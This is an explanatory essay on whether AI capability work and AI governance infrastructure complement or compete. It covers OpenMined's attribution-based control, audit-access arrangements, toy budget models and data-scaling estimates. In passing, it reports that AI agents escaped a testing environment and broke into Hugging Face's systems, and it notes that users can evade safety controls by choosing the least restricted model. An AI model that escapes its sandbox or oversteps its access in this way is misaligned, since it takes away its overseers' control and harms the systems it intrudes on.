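# Are AI capability progress and AI governance infrastructure complementary or competing priorities?

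## What is being compared, and what "complementary" and "competing" mean

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what it can do, and gains may come from data, computing power, training methods or the tools around the model. Governance infrastructure is the technical and institutional equipment that lets people other than a system's operator set, check or enforce limits on it. It includes secure computing, access controls, logs and arrangements for outside auditors. Researchers disagree about how the two affect each other. Some, chiefly at OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for using data without handing it over, think that capability and oversight both lack the same thing, and that one set of tools could supply it. Others think that oversight takes money, chips, staff and time away from capability work. Still others see faster capability progress as a drawback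 in itself.

### A hospital, a developer and its investigators

Two events involving OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in July 2026 show both sides of the dispute. Sheba Medical Center, an Israeli hospital, announced that its clinicians would use OpenAI's models throughout the institution, under an agreement that OpenAI will not train its models on Sheba's data. The same month, autonomous agents (programs that take actions on their own) running on OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of the breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information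 from their report.

So the hospital keeps its records out of the developer's training runs, and the developer doesn't give outsiders access to its model, but neither is an outright refusal. A contract term doesn't prove that OpenAI asked to train on the records and was refused. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors, who may receive source code, training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model), depending on what each assessment needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the terms, noting that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the assessors' teams and can withhold information from one of the four, Apollo Research, to protect intellectual property.

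There are clearer refusals, though they involve other parties. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* reports that major medical institutions often decline AI partnerships over privacy and control, but OpenMined doesn't name any of them. Some institutions do agree to partnerships. The Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, for example, recently agreed to develop a healthcare model together, according to TechTarget's *Optum, Anthropic team up on AI*.

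Hospitals and AI labs give similar reasons for withholding information, and neither can take it back once it is shared. *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, by Trask and Strahm of OpenMined, argues that anyone who shares data hands over a copy and loses all control over how it is later used. In the studies covered by *Perceptions of, Barriers to, and Facilitators of the Use of AI*, a review of qualitative research in primary care, physicians feared that companies with purely economic interests would use patients' information without authority. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, cites people familiar with the talks who said labs fear evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's own reasons for not publishing everything: some information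 could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

AI capability work and governance work may be able to share equipment, but they also draw on the same staff time. An engineer who spends a week preparing a secure room for investigators does not spend that week training a model. Because both can be true at once, "complementary" and "competing" need definitions before anyone can weigh the evidence.

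### How a language model gains capability

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are used to calculate the probability of each possible next token from the tokens before it. These weights are set by training. In pre-training, the long first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights, batch by batch, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Trask and Strahm put the training set of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, one of the largest such models, at 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 180 terabytes of text.

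Reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training. The model makes many attempts at a task, a checking program, person or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI trained its o-series models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the reasoning such a model writes out before it answers. For this kind of training, a developer needs tasks with some way to tell good attempts from bad ones, rather than the text used in pre-training. A hospital's solved cases would be a natural source because their outcomes are on record.

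Inference is running a finished model to get an answer. Each run takes computing power, and a model often answers better when it can do more working before it answers. With retrieval, a program searches a store of documents at this stage for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the owner of the store can remove a document at any time. Removing the effects of a document used in pre-training is much harder, because training on it made small changes throughout the weights.

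Sheba's records could therefore have reached OpenAI's models by several routes. Under the agreement, OpenAI may not train on the records, but the system does use the hospital's own clinical protocols, care pathways and policy documents, most likely through some form of retrieval, so that its answers follow the hospital's approved practice. This gives the hospital a more capable tool without changing the model's weights.

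*Comprehensive AI Governance Requires Addressing Non-Model Capability Gains*, a position paper published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, distinguishes three kinds of these gains: "inference gain" from more computing power at the time of use, "systems gain" from the software around the model, and "asset gain" from giving a model restricted assets. It mainly argues that if capability keeps rising after training stops, a regime that relies on testing the model before release will miss part of the rise. This also matters when estimating the value of private data, because a data owner can add to what an AI system does without contributing any data to pre-training.

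### Governance infrastructure, safety research and regulation

People use the word "safety" for governance infrastructure, for research that makes AI systems less dangerous, and for regulation. The three cost different amounts, and different people pay for them. For example, a model should refuse to help build a weapon. Safety research produces the method the developer uses to train it to refuse. Governance infrastructure is the log of such requests, which an outside auditor can search and the developer cannot secretly edit. Regulation is the law that requires the developer to keep the log. Any of these can exist without the others. A model may refuse every time without anyone outside the company being able to confirm it, and a good log may show that the model does not refuse.

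Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) draw a similar line in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. They define AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI, and technical AI governance as the technical analysis and tools that support this. They distinguish technical AI governance from AI safety because it does not aim directly at making systems safer. Governance infrastructure, as used here, differs slightly from technical AI governance. It covers equipment and institutions, such as a body that accredits auditors, but not analysis. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes modifying an agent's behaviour from building systems outside the agent, such as protocols that tie an action to the agent and user responsible for it. It compares these systems to HTTPS, which secures web traffic whatever the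 character of the website.

Governance infrastructure overlaps with safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides safety research into risk assessment, the development of trustworthy systems, control of systems in use, and the resilience of society to failures. It lists secure infrastructure for evaluations under risk assessment. A test for deception is perhaps best thought of as research while somebody is inventing it, and as infrastructure once an auditor has the access and computing power to run it on a live model. But Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not suffice without incentives and accountability that make developers use them.

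Regulation and infrastructure can also exist without each other. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, already required developers to report critical safety incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but Goyal and colleagues note that its definition of such incidents was too narrow to cover the breach. The investigators still gained access, by agreement. Commitments can also be made before the means to fulfil them exist. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation but, as Reuters noted, does not specify how anyone should carry it out. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the highest, an auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company under audit. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible,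 technically or organisationally, so nobody could comply with a law that required them today.

This matters for the comparison because people often use evidence about one of these activities in arguments about another. For example, we can't infer the cost of audit access from a lab's spending on safety research, and the cost of complying with a clumsy statute is not a reason to oppose building a secure room.

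### Four relations

Let V(x, g) be how much someone gets of what they want from AI work when x units of resources go to capability and g units go to governance infrastructure. Capability and governance infrastructure are **complements** if an extra unit of x adds more to V when g is larger, meaning the cross-derivative ∂²V/∂x∂g is positive. An extra unit of g then also adds more to V when x is larger.

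Claims of complementarity are common in the governance literature. Brundage and colleagues expect good audits to let people invest in AI and deploy it with more confidence, especially in high-stakes sectors. Casper and colleagues describe doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to their adoption, so reducing those doubts would enable innovation as well as guard against harm. If they are right, a more capable agent is worth more when oversight works, because more people will be willing to use it. This claim about how buyers behave is plausible, but the direction of the effect is much easier to argue for than its size, and the size matters a great deal.

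Two activities are **rivals for a budget** if they draw on the same limited pool, so that x + g cannot exceed some total. Any two things a lab pays for are rivals in this sense, even chips and office chairs, whether or not they help each other. The pool can also be something other than money, such as staff time. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic gave six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. The hardware costs little by a lab's standards, but the hours that senior researchers spend in interviews may be harder to spare.

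**Joint products** come from one investment, as wool and mutton come from one sheep. Economies of scope exist when producing two things together costs less than producing them separately: C(d, a) < C(d, 0) + C(0, a). Here d might be a service that lets a developer compute on hospital records without copying them, and a might be a service that lets an auditor examine the developer's model without copying it. In a hypothetical case, the first would cost 6 million dollars alone and the second 5 million, but one secure facility could house both for 8 million, so the economy of scope is 3 million. Economies of scope concern the cost of supplying two things, whereas complementarity concerns the value of having them. A shared facility can therefore be worth building even if neither service makes the other more valuable. The hospital project and the auditor may still compete for its hours if it is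 full.

The most ambitious view is that the two priorities are **two descriptions of one problem**. OpenMined makes a claim of this kind when it traces problems with evaluations, privacy, copyright and much else to the lack of attribution-based control, a property of an AI system in which data owners decide which predictions their data supports and users decide which sources their predictions rely on. Read strictly, such a claim implies that nobody can solve one half of the problem without solving the other. The METR arrangement is some evidence against that reading, because a desk, a laptop and terms of publication get an evaluator into a lab but do nothing for a hospital worried about its records. A defender can make the looser claim that a single remedy would solve both halves. This is a claim about economies of scope, and the way to test it is to compare the cost of that remedy with the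 cost of two separate ones.

Some supporters of the idea rightly point out that the two access problems are similar. Reuel and colleagues, who include OpenMined's executive director, Andrew Trask, arrange their field's open problems in a grid, with privacy-preserving access to datasets in the same row as outside access to models. But the problems may still differ, and their similarity alone does not produce a saving. Reuel and colleagues also warn that some aims in the grid conflict, since giving broad access to a system may make it harder to keep secure.

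### An invented budget

A small example, with made-up numbers, shows how two things can be complements and still compete for money. A lab has 100 units to divide between capability work x and access infrastructure g, so that x = 100 − g. The capability that it ends up with is

K = √(x(1 + βg)).

The square root means that spending has diminishing returns. When g is zero, quadrupling spending doubles capability. β measures how much each unit of access infrastructure multiplies the yield of capability work, for instance by opening up data that owners would otherwise withhold.

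The two are complements whenever β is above 0, because the cross-derivative, β/(4K), is then positive. Access infrastructure therefore makes capability work more productive. With β at 0.005, raising x from 75 to 76 adds about 0.058 to K if there is no access infrastructure and about 0.061 if there are 25 units of it.

Substituting for x and squaring gives K² = 100 + (100β − 1)g − βg². When g is small, the last term is negligible, so the lab gains from spending a little on g only if β exceeds 0.01. The best g is 50 − 1/(2β) above that threshold and 0 below it.

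| Units for g | Units left for x | K when β = 0.005 | K when β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| 25 | 75 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 75 | 25 | 5.9 | 7.9 |

At β = 0.005, the lab does best with no access infrastructure, and every unit it buys lowers K, even if the two are complements. At β = 0.02, it does best with 25 units and would buy that many without being persuaded. Each unit beyond 25 lowers K, and at 50 units K is back to 10, the same as with none. If a regulator asked for 40 units, the lab would have a K of 10.4, more than if it had bought none, but it would still object to the last 15. Its lobbyists could truthfully say that oversight competes with capability, because they would be comparing 40 units with 25. The regulator, comparing 40 units with none, could truthfully answer that the lab is better off with the infrastructure.

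The case of β = 0.02 also shows how complementarity differs from fungibility, which is easy to confuse with it. Goyal and colleagues call two audit resources fungible if an auditor can do equally well with less of one and more of the other. In their experiments on estimating a classifier's unfairness, data and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals, which leaves room to negotiate what an auditor receives. By that standard x and g are fungible here too, because the lab reaches a K of 10 with 100 units of x and none of g, or with 50 of each. Yet they remain complements throughout, so being able to trade one for the other while holding K constant does not determine the sign of the cross-effect.

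Two changes to the example show the effects of the other relations. In the first, β is 0.005 and a foundation or a government pays for 25 units of g. The lab keeps all 100 units for x, and K rises to 10.6. The lab would not buy the infrastructure itself, but it benefits from receiving it as a gift, because the gift removes the rivalry and leaves the complementarity. In the second, β is still 0.005 and the lab pays, but 60 per cent of the cost of g is for equipment that capability work needs anyway, such as secure servers. Then x falls by only 0.4 for each unit of g, and the threshold for β drops from 0.01 to 0.004. The lab now does best by buying 25 units, which gives a K just under 10.1, so this economy of scope makes the infrastructure marginally worth buying.

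The formula is a toy model, and some of its results are specific to it. For example, the lab never gives g more than half the budget, however large β becomes. The formula also leaves out time, though a lab may worry more about a month's delay to a release than about the bill for the audit. The gap between the two conditions does carry over to real cases. A cross-effect above zero is enough to show that oversight helps capability work, but showing that a lab would choose to pay for oversight requires a cross-effect large enough to cover the price.

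### For whom?

So far only K has counted, which is roughly how a lab would see it if it cared only about capability. Real labs have further reasons on both sides. For example, an audit may increase customers' trust in a developer, but it may also expose secrets. Anthropic's terms for METR are a compromise between these. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's development was going, with a good deal redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. The first reason serves Anthropic,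 while the second might serve everybody. Readers of the study cannot tell how much was redacted for each reason, and McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

A government wants things that the lab's K leaves out, such as the ability to find out what a system can do before the system does it. In the example with β at 0.02, a government that also valued each unit of g at 0.02 for its own sake, beyond its effect on K, would want about 35 units where the lab wants 25. The extra ten units would lower K only from 10.6 to 10.5, but the lab would bear that loss and the government would get most of the benefit. Governments' interests also differ, and audit access for one state's officials may be worth little to another's. After Anthropic declined the British test, Semafor reported fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models.

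For society as a whole, the sum includes people who neither build nor regulate AI systems but bear much of the harm when one goes wrong. K may also have a negative sign in this sum. Someone who believes that capability is already growing too fast for anyone to manage will not count a rise in K as a benefit. For that person a high β is bad news, because access infrastructure would then increase both oversight and the speed of capability growth, and whether to want it would depend on how much it increased each.

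## The argument that data access and oversight are one problem

OpenMined's view that data access and oversight are one problem grew out of work on privacy. Andrew Trask, its executive director, recalls in Lambert's *Interviewing Andrew Trask on how language models should store (and access) information* that he started his career in 2011 at a company that ran language software inside organisations whose data was too sensitive for the cloud. He later studied language models at Oxford, found that data was hard to get there too, and moved into privacy research. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out a framework for allowing the agreed uses of information while preventing others, built from five guarantees about inputs, outputs and who governs the flow. A secret ballot is an old example of structured transparency, because the public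 learns the count without learning how any individual voted.

Oversight was part of the framework from the start. A tax auditor normally has to read a company's accounts to look for fraud, so the audit gives one more person the chance to misuse them. Trask and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. They propose addressing it with privacy-enhancing technologies, which compute on data while limiting what anyone learns about it. An auditor could test hidden accounts for signs of fraud and learn only the result. A medical researcher could use similar methods to find the average weight of a city's newborns without receiving any hospital's records.

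Trask encountered the problems of data access and oversight together in 2021 and 2022, when OpenMined was working with Twitter. Twitter wanted to study whether its algorithms were biased but had no reliable demographic data about its users. The US Census Bureau collects such data, but by law the data can't leave the bureau. This is perhaps the clearest case for treating the two problems together, because the people doing the oversight lacked the private data they needed.

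OpenMined also builds the software it recommends. Its library, PySyft, runs on a data owner's server and gives outsiders a mock version of the data. An outsider writes a program that works on the mock data, and the owner decides whether to run it on the real data. Trask told Lambert that Reddit uses PySyft in its programme for external researchers. OpenMined gives the software away but depends on grants and donations, which a persuasive argument helps it win. Trask is also a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, a developer that would gain from more data. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with no stake in PySyft, though they do not make the argument wrong.

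### Copies, sums and bundles

The argument starts from the **copy problem**, which is that whoever receives a copy of information controls its later use. A court may punish misuse afterwards, but the sender can no longer prevent it. Copying also hurts the market for data. Trask and Strahm point out that each buyer gets a copy and can then compete with the seller by reselling the data or the insights in it. Most owners therefore keep valuable data to themselves.

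The same applies to a developer's weights, so hospitals and developers might both agree more readily to **governed access**, or use for agreed purposes, under enforced rules, without handing over a copy. But Trask and colleagues concede that nobody can fully solve the copy problem, and suggest that perhaps nobody should. Privacy-enhancing technologies can remove the need to make a copy, but they can't recover one that has already been made.

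*AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a 2025 OpenMined position paper, describes a further difficulty, the **addition problem**. Someone who has only the sum 7 cannot tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. Training a neural network involves a vast number of such sums, because the training program adds together the corrections computed from the separate examples in each batch when it adjusts the weights. OpenMined puts the number of paths by which the examples could have affected the result at up to the order of (w × n)^t, for w weights, n examples and t steps. With only a thousand weights, a thousand examples and ten steps, that is 10^60 paths, far too many to trace. Researchers can estimate how much an example influenced a prediction with methods that take less computation, but OpenMined doubts that these can recover information that addition has destroyed.

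The paper's alternative is concatenation, which keeps the 1 and the 6 side by side instead of adding them. A developer can still freely mix knowledge such as grammar and arithmetic, which appears in nearly every source and belongs to nobody. But OpenMined would keep knowledge that comes from one source, such as a company's manufacturing process, in a separate part of the system.

Copying and addition together produce what OpenMined calls **use bundling**. A data owner must either support every prediction the model will ever make or withhold the data from training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital values the use of its records for diagnosis at 5 and for drug research at 3, but puts the harm from insurers using them to set prices at 10. The bundle is worth −2, so the hospital refuses and both good uses are lost. If the harm is only 6, the bundle is worth 2, so the hospital agrees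 and insurers can use the records to set prices. If the hospital could control each use, it would allow the first two and refuse the third, for a value of 8 in both cases.

The example shows why someone might treat data access and oversight as one problem, since unbundling the uses of the data fixes what goes wrong at both hospitals. AI capability suffers when the first hospital refuses, because developers lose useful data. The second hospital consents, and this leads to a misuse that nobody can stop, which is a failure of governance.

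### Attribution-based control and the network

OpenMined proposes attribution-based control (ABC) as a remedy. ABC requires that data owners control which predictions their data supports and that users control which sources their predictions rely on. In OpenMined's introduction to ABC, the first condition also covers other resources, such as computing power, and both owners and users can change their choices from one prediction to the next. Trask and Strahm present ABC as a set of criteria rather than a technology, so any design that meets both conditions would count.

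The owner's control can vary in degree. Trask suggested to Lambert that engineers could borrow from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much an output can change when someone removes one person or source from the data. Its users set a "privacy budget", which caps each source's influence to protect it. Trask would turn the cap into an influence budget that an owner could raise or lower for a particular prediction. A newspaper might let its archive slightly shape an answer given to a student, and let it shape an answer given to a paying subscriber much more.

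Neither of the usual ways to distribute a model meets the two conditions. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and decides what the model may be used for. With an open model, anyone can download the weights and use them for almost anything. OpenMined's position paper proposes a third option, "network-sourced" AI, in which data sources stay on servers that their owners run. A user asks a question and chooses which sources to trust. A general model, which supplies the grammar and reasoning, queries those sources live. Each server contributes only if its owner's rules allow it, and the system combines the contributions into an answer with a record of where they came from. If an owner withdraws, later answers will not draw on that owner's data.

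This requires more than privacy. In federated learning, a developer might send a model to ten hospitals, train it at each one, and merge the results, so the records never leave the hospitals. But the developer keeps the merged model and decides how to use it. OpenMined objects that federated learning protects the data during training but leaves use bundling in place.

OpenMined has since restated the case in several ways. *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* contrasts the network with a future in which a few models absorb all information, and with the present "muddle" of scraping, paywalls and lawsuits. It describes the Syft software, combined with ABC, as an existing layer of the network, but predicts that standards bodies and rating systems will eventually be necessary too. OpenMined's *What is Broad Listening?* gives the network a civic purpose, letting one person hear from millions without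 exposing any of them. It lists AI alignment among the reasons for building the network, on the grounds that nobody can align AI with human values without a way to find out what people value. In *It’s Time to Harvest the Secure AI Tech Tree*, a 2026 talk for the Foresight Institute, Trask asked what single product would result from combining the many separate techniques for secure AI.

The most detailed restatement followed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the logs because they contained attack code, so the team turned to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the providers could not check who was asking or where the logs came from, and that verified answers could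 have justified a narrow exception. It extends ABC to a third party, the model provider, which controls the parts of the model it contributes. It also proposes that "prediction sovereignty", where people can see and control what goes into each prediction, is a better goal than ownership of the model. It acknowledges that tracing an answer to its sources becomes much harder once someone has merged the weights of several models.

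### The argument in five premises

Trask, Strahm and OpenMined do not set out their argument formally. Put as numbered premises, it is roughly this:

1. Lack of access to private data limits AI capability.
2. Developers can keep a model separable by data source without serious loss of performance. (A separable model is one whose parts or knowledge stores people can trace to particular sources and switch on or off.)
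3. Engineers can enforce the owners' control by technical means, so that owners need not trust whoever operates the system.
4. The same control supplies oversight of AI.
5. Data owners and AI labs would take part.

The conclusion is that ABC would improve capability and oversight together.

If premise 1 is false, ABC might still be fair to data owners, but it would do little to improve capability. Trask and Strahm base this premise on an estimate that the world holds over a million times more data than the largest training sets contain.

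Premises 2 and 3 are of little use without each other. Even if a model is separable, its operator can ignore the owners' choices unless something enforces them. And if the model is an inseparable mixture, even perfect enforcement only lets an owner switch the whole model on or off, so use bundling returns. OpenMined's publications differ on how certain premise 2 is. Trask and Strahm call ABC "an achievable present reality" whose components only need assembling, but the position paper lists three hypotheses that still need testing: that networks can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to a source, that developers can divide the latter by source, and that they can recombine the parts efficiently.

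Premise 5 depends on the first three, since data owners have a reason to join only if they have real control, and labs have a reason to join only if the data is worth having. Trask and Strahm expect owners to earn something like a musician's royalty each time their data is useful. They also propose a government programme modelled on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which suggests they don't expect the market to build the network on its own.

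Premise 4 links data supply to governance. Trask and Strahm's essay barely uses it, because they argue mainly that ABC would bring more data to AI. Someone could accept their whole case and still think overseeing AI is a separate problem.

One defense of premise 4, which OpenMined makes in its position paper, is that ABC would let data owners withdraw support when their data contributes to a harmful output, which they cannot do today. Trask put it more bluntly to Lambert, saying that deleting the biology data from a retrieval model's store would stop the model from knowing about biology. Lambert replied that some of the knowledge would probably remain in the weights. OpenMined also appeals to representation, arguing that ABC would spread control over a model's behavior from a handful of people at an AI company to everyone whose data the model uses.

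Both defences assume that owners will use their control in the public interest. In the invented example, the hospital refused the insurers because it disliked what they would do. If they had offered it enough money, it might have agreed, and ABC would have enforced that agreement just as effectively. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic", and give the example of a malevolent actor who trains a system on people's online activity with perfect encryption and uses the results to manipulate them. Users' control can also weaken oversight. OpenMined warns that when a system offers several models, a user can avoid safety controls by picking the least restricted one.

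The remaining defence is that the computing methods that protect a hospital's records can also protect a developer's model during an outside audit. OpenMined ran a first trial of this in 2024 with the UK's AI safety institute and Anthropic. It used a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove which program it is running. The institute supplied test data and Anthropic supplied a model, and neither could see the other's input. Both inputs were simulated, so the trial tested the procedure for running a joint computation and produced no findings about Claude. More importantly for the "one problem" argument, the trial did not involve ABC. Nobody needed to divide a model by source or let data owners veto predictions. The trial therefore supports the more modest conclusion that data access and oversight can share tools.

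The table sets out what each version of the conclusion requires.

| Conclusion | What it needs |
|---|---|
| ABC would raise capability by bringing in private data | Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
| ABC would improve capability and oversight together | All five premises |
| Data access and oversight are one problem | All five, and a further premise that nothing except ABC would solve either |
| Data access and oversight can share some tools | Weaker versions of 1, 3 and 5 |

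Data access and oversight can share tools as long as some private data is useful, technology can enforce the terms of one agreed computation, and some owners and labs are willing to try it. The same enclave could run a hospital's approved calculation and an auditor's test even if premises 2 and 4 were both false. Even all five premises together do not show that data access and oversight are one problem, because one tool can solve two different problems.

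### The claim that AI's risks reduce to missing ABC

OpenMined's introduction to ABC opens with something like the missing premise, that many of AI's risks "can be reduced to the lack of attribution-based control in AI systems". It traces that lack to the overuse of addition and copying. It names seven areas of risk: AI evaluations, privacy, value alignment, copyright, concentration of power, loss of control, and hallucinations (plausible but false statements). Hallucinations, on this account, happen when a model combines unrelated pieces of data without recording where they came from, so a medical student cannot tell whether an answer rests on a journal or a less reliable source.

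"Reduced to" presumably means that missing ABC is the main cause of these risks. Then supplying ABC should remove most of each risk, and measures that leave ABC out should not. To test the first prediction on hallucinations, researchers could build a system that meets both conditions of ABC, ask it questions whose answers are in the sources that users have chosen, and count the statements that none of those sources supports. If the system made unsupported statements about as often as an ordinary model of similar ability, missing ABC would not be the main cause of hallucinations. For AI evaluations, the second prediction would be in doubt if an outside evaluator got everything a thorough evaluation needs from a developer whose models had no ABC. Because the claim is about "many" risks, one failure would not refute it, but failures in most of the seven areas would make it hard to defend.

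Loss of control looks like the weakest item on the list. An agent could draw only on sources whose owners had approved its task and still break out of its testing environment, because the owners' approval governs only what the agent knows. OpenMined accepts that its approach "would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion" at Hugging Face. The approach might have helped the security team investigate afterwards, but that is a much smaller claim than the one in the introduction.

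## Is capability held back by lack of access to private data?

OpenMined's first premise is that lack of access to private data limits what AI systems can do. Trask and Strahm estimate that the world has digitised 180 to 200 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), while developers train leading models on a few hundred terabytes. They conclude that AI is limited by access to data rather than by its scarcity. That conclusion depends on what the data contains and how much a model would gain from it.

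### How much data is there?

The arithmetic is correct, but the essay's title, if anything, understates the ratio, since 180 zettabytes is a billion times the 180 terabytes that Trask and Strahm estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth. "A million times" fits the Internet Archive better, because 180 zettabytes is about 1.8 million times its 100 petabytes.

But the 180 zettabytes is probably the amount of data that people and machines create or copy in a year, not the amount stored. It matches a forecast by IDC, a market research firm, which presumably counts a film streamed to a million homes a million times. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* gives 64.2 zettabytes for 2020 and forecasts growth of 23 per cent a year, which comes to 181 zettabytes in 2025. Less than 2 per cent of the new data from 2020 was kept into 2021. All the world's storage devices could hold 6.7 zettabytes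 in 2020, and would hold about 16 in 2025 at the growth rate IDC forecast for storage. On these figures, most of the 180 zettabytes no longer exists, so no access arrangement could make it available.

Even for the part that survives, bytes are a poor measure of what a model can learn. Dataset size has no universal unit, since researchers count text in tokens, images in pictures and video in clips (Our World in Data, 2026). Trask and Strahm assume six bytes per token of text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) treats a second of video as roughly 30 tokens, or 108,000 tokens an hour. If that hour takes up two gigabytes, each video token uses about 3,000 times as many bytes as a text token. Backups add bytes but no information. A sensor that reports the same temperature every ten seconds adds very little information, and IDC identifies connected devices as the fastest-growing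 source of data. Trask and Strahm argue that private data is unusually good because organisations check the records they depend on. That is plausible for patient files and accounts, but those are a small part of the total zettabytes.

OpenMined's position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, also compares text alone, which shrinks the gap to a factor of about 3,500. It estimates that people produce 150 trillion tokens a day, or 55 quadrillion a year. The factor of 3,500 is right for Llama 3, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, but for Behemoth's 30 trillion it is about 1,800. Both are far below the "six orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract.

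The same paragraph mistakenly puts email and instant messages alone at over 1,850 trillion tokens a day, twelve times the 150 trillion it gives for all human text. Both figures come from Mark Cummins's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024), on the blog Educating Silicon. There, the 1,850 trillion is the total amount stored: 650 trillion tokens of messages and 1,200 trillion of email. Cummins guesses that companies keep about three years of messages and five years of email. His 150 trillion a day is mostly speech. He multiplies the number of people old enough to talk by 16,000 words a day each, and thinks that about 1 per cent of the total leaves a record, mainly as messages and email.

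| What is counted | Amount | Multiple of Behemoth's training set |
|---|---|---|
| Data created or copied in 2025 | 180 zettabytes | 1,000,000,000 |
| World storage capacity in 2025, on IDC's growth rate | 16 zettabytes | 90,000,000 |
| Everything people say or write in a year | 55 quadrillion tokens | 1,800 |
| Stored email and messages | 1,850 trillion tokens | 60 |
| Public text, adjusted for quality and reuse | 300 trillion tokens | 10 |

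A factor of 60 is still a lot of text, but much of it is chat, and the average WhatsApp message in Cummins's source has fewer than six words. The count leaves out genomes, transactions and sensor readings, which may be more valuable.

Cummins's figures also cast doubt on the copy problem as an explanation. He estimates that Google holds around 400 trillion tokens in Gmail, more than all the usable public text in the table. Google develops AI and already has a copy of this data, but he thinks privacy rules out using it. He also reports that Meta kept its users' posts out of Llama 3. Control over how the data is used might ease the privacy worry, but removing the need to hand over copies would not.

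### What sixty times more text would do

Researchers estimate the value of extra data with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. They predict a model's loss, a measure that falls as the model gives higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

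where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The constant is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for having too small a model, and the third is the penalty for having too little data.

At Behemoth's 30 trillion tokens, the data penalty is about 0.07. Adding all the stored email and messages in Cummins's estimate would increase the data about 60-fold and cut the penalty to about 0.02. Increasing the data to a million times Behemoth's total would remove almost all of the remaining 0.02, leaving almost nothing for more data to improve. The exact figures are unreliable because the fit comes from much smaller models, but the shape of the curve matters more, with each tenfold increase in data roughly halving the remaining penalty. A small fall in loss can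 still bring a noticeable gain in ability, so the 60-fold increase may well be worth having, but going from there to a million-fold would add little.

Training on more data also takes more computing power. Trask and Strahm think secretive labs are not training on 10 to 100 times more data than the labs that publish their figures, because doing so would take 10 to 100 times more computing power. The same reasoning applies to private data, and the computing power needed rises faster if the model grows too. Villalobos and colleagues use a rule of thumb from Hoffmann that a developer gets the most from a fixed amount of computing power with about 20 training tokens per weight. By that rule, sixty times the data needs sixty times the weights, and so about 3,600 times the computing power.

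Public text could still run out, though forecasts of when have changed. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision put the usable stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the most likely exhaustion date around 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032. The estimate changed because carefully filtered web pages turned out to train models better than books and scientific papers, which raised the stock fivefold, and because models could be trained on the same text several times without much harm, which raised it by another factor of two to five. Exhaustion could come sooner if developers exceed the rule of thumb and train small models on far more text, as they often do to make the finished model cheaper to run.

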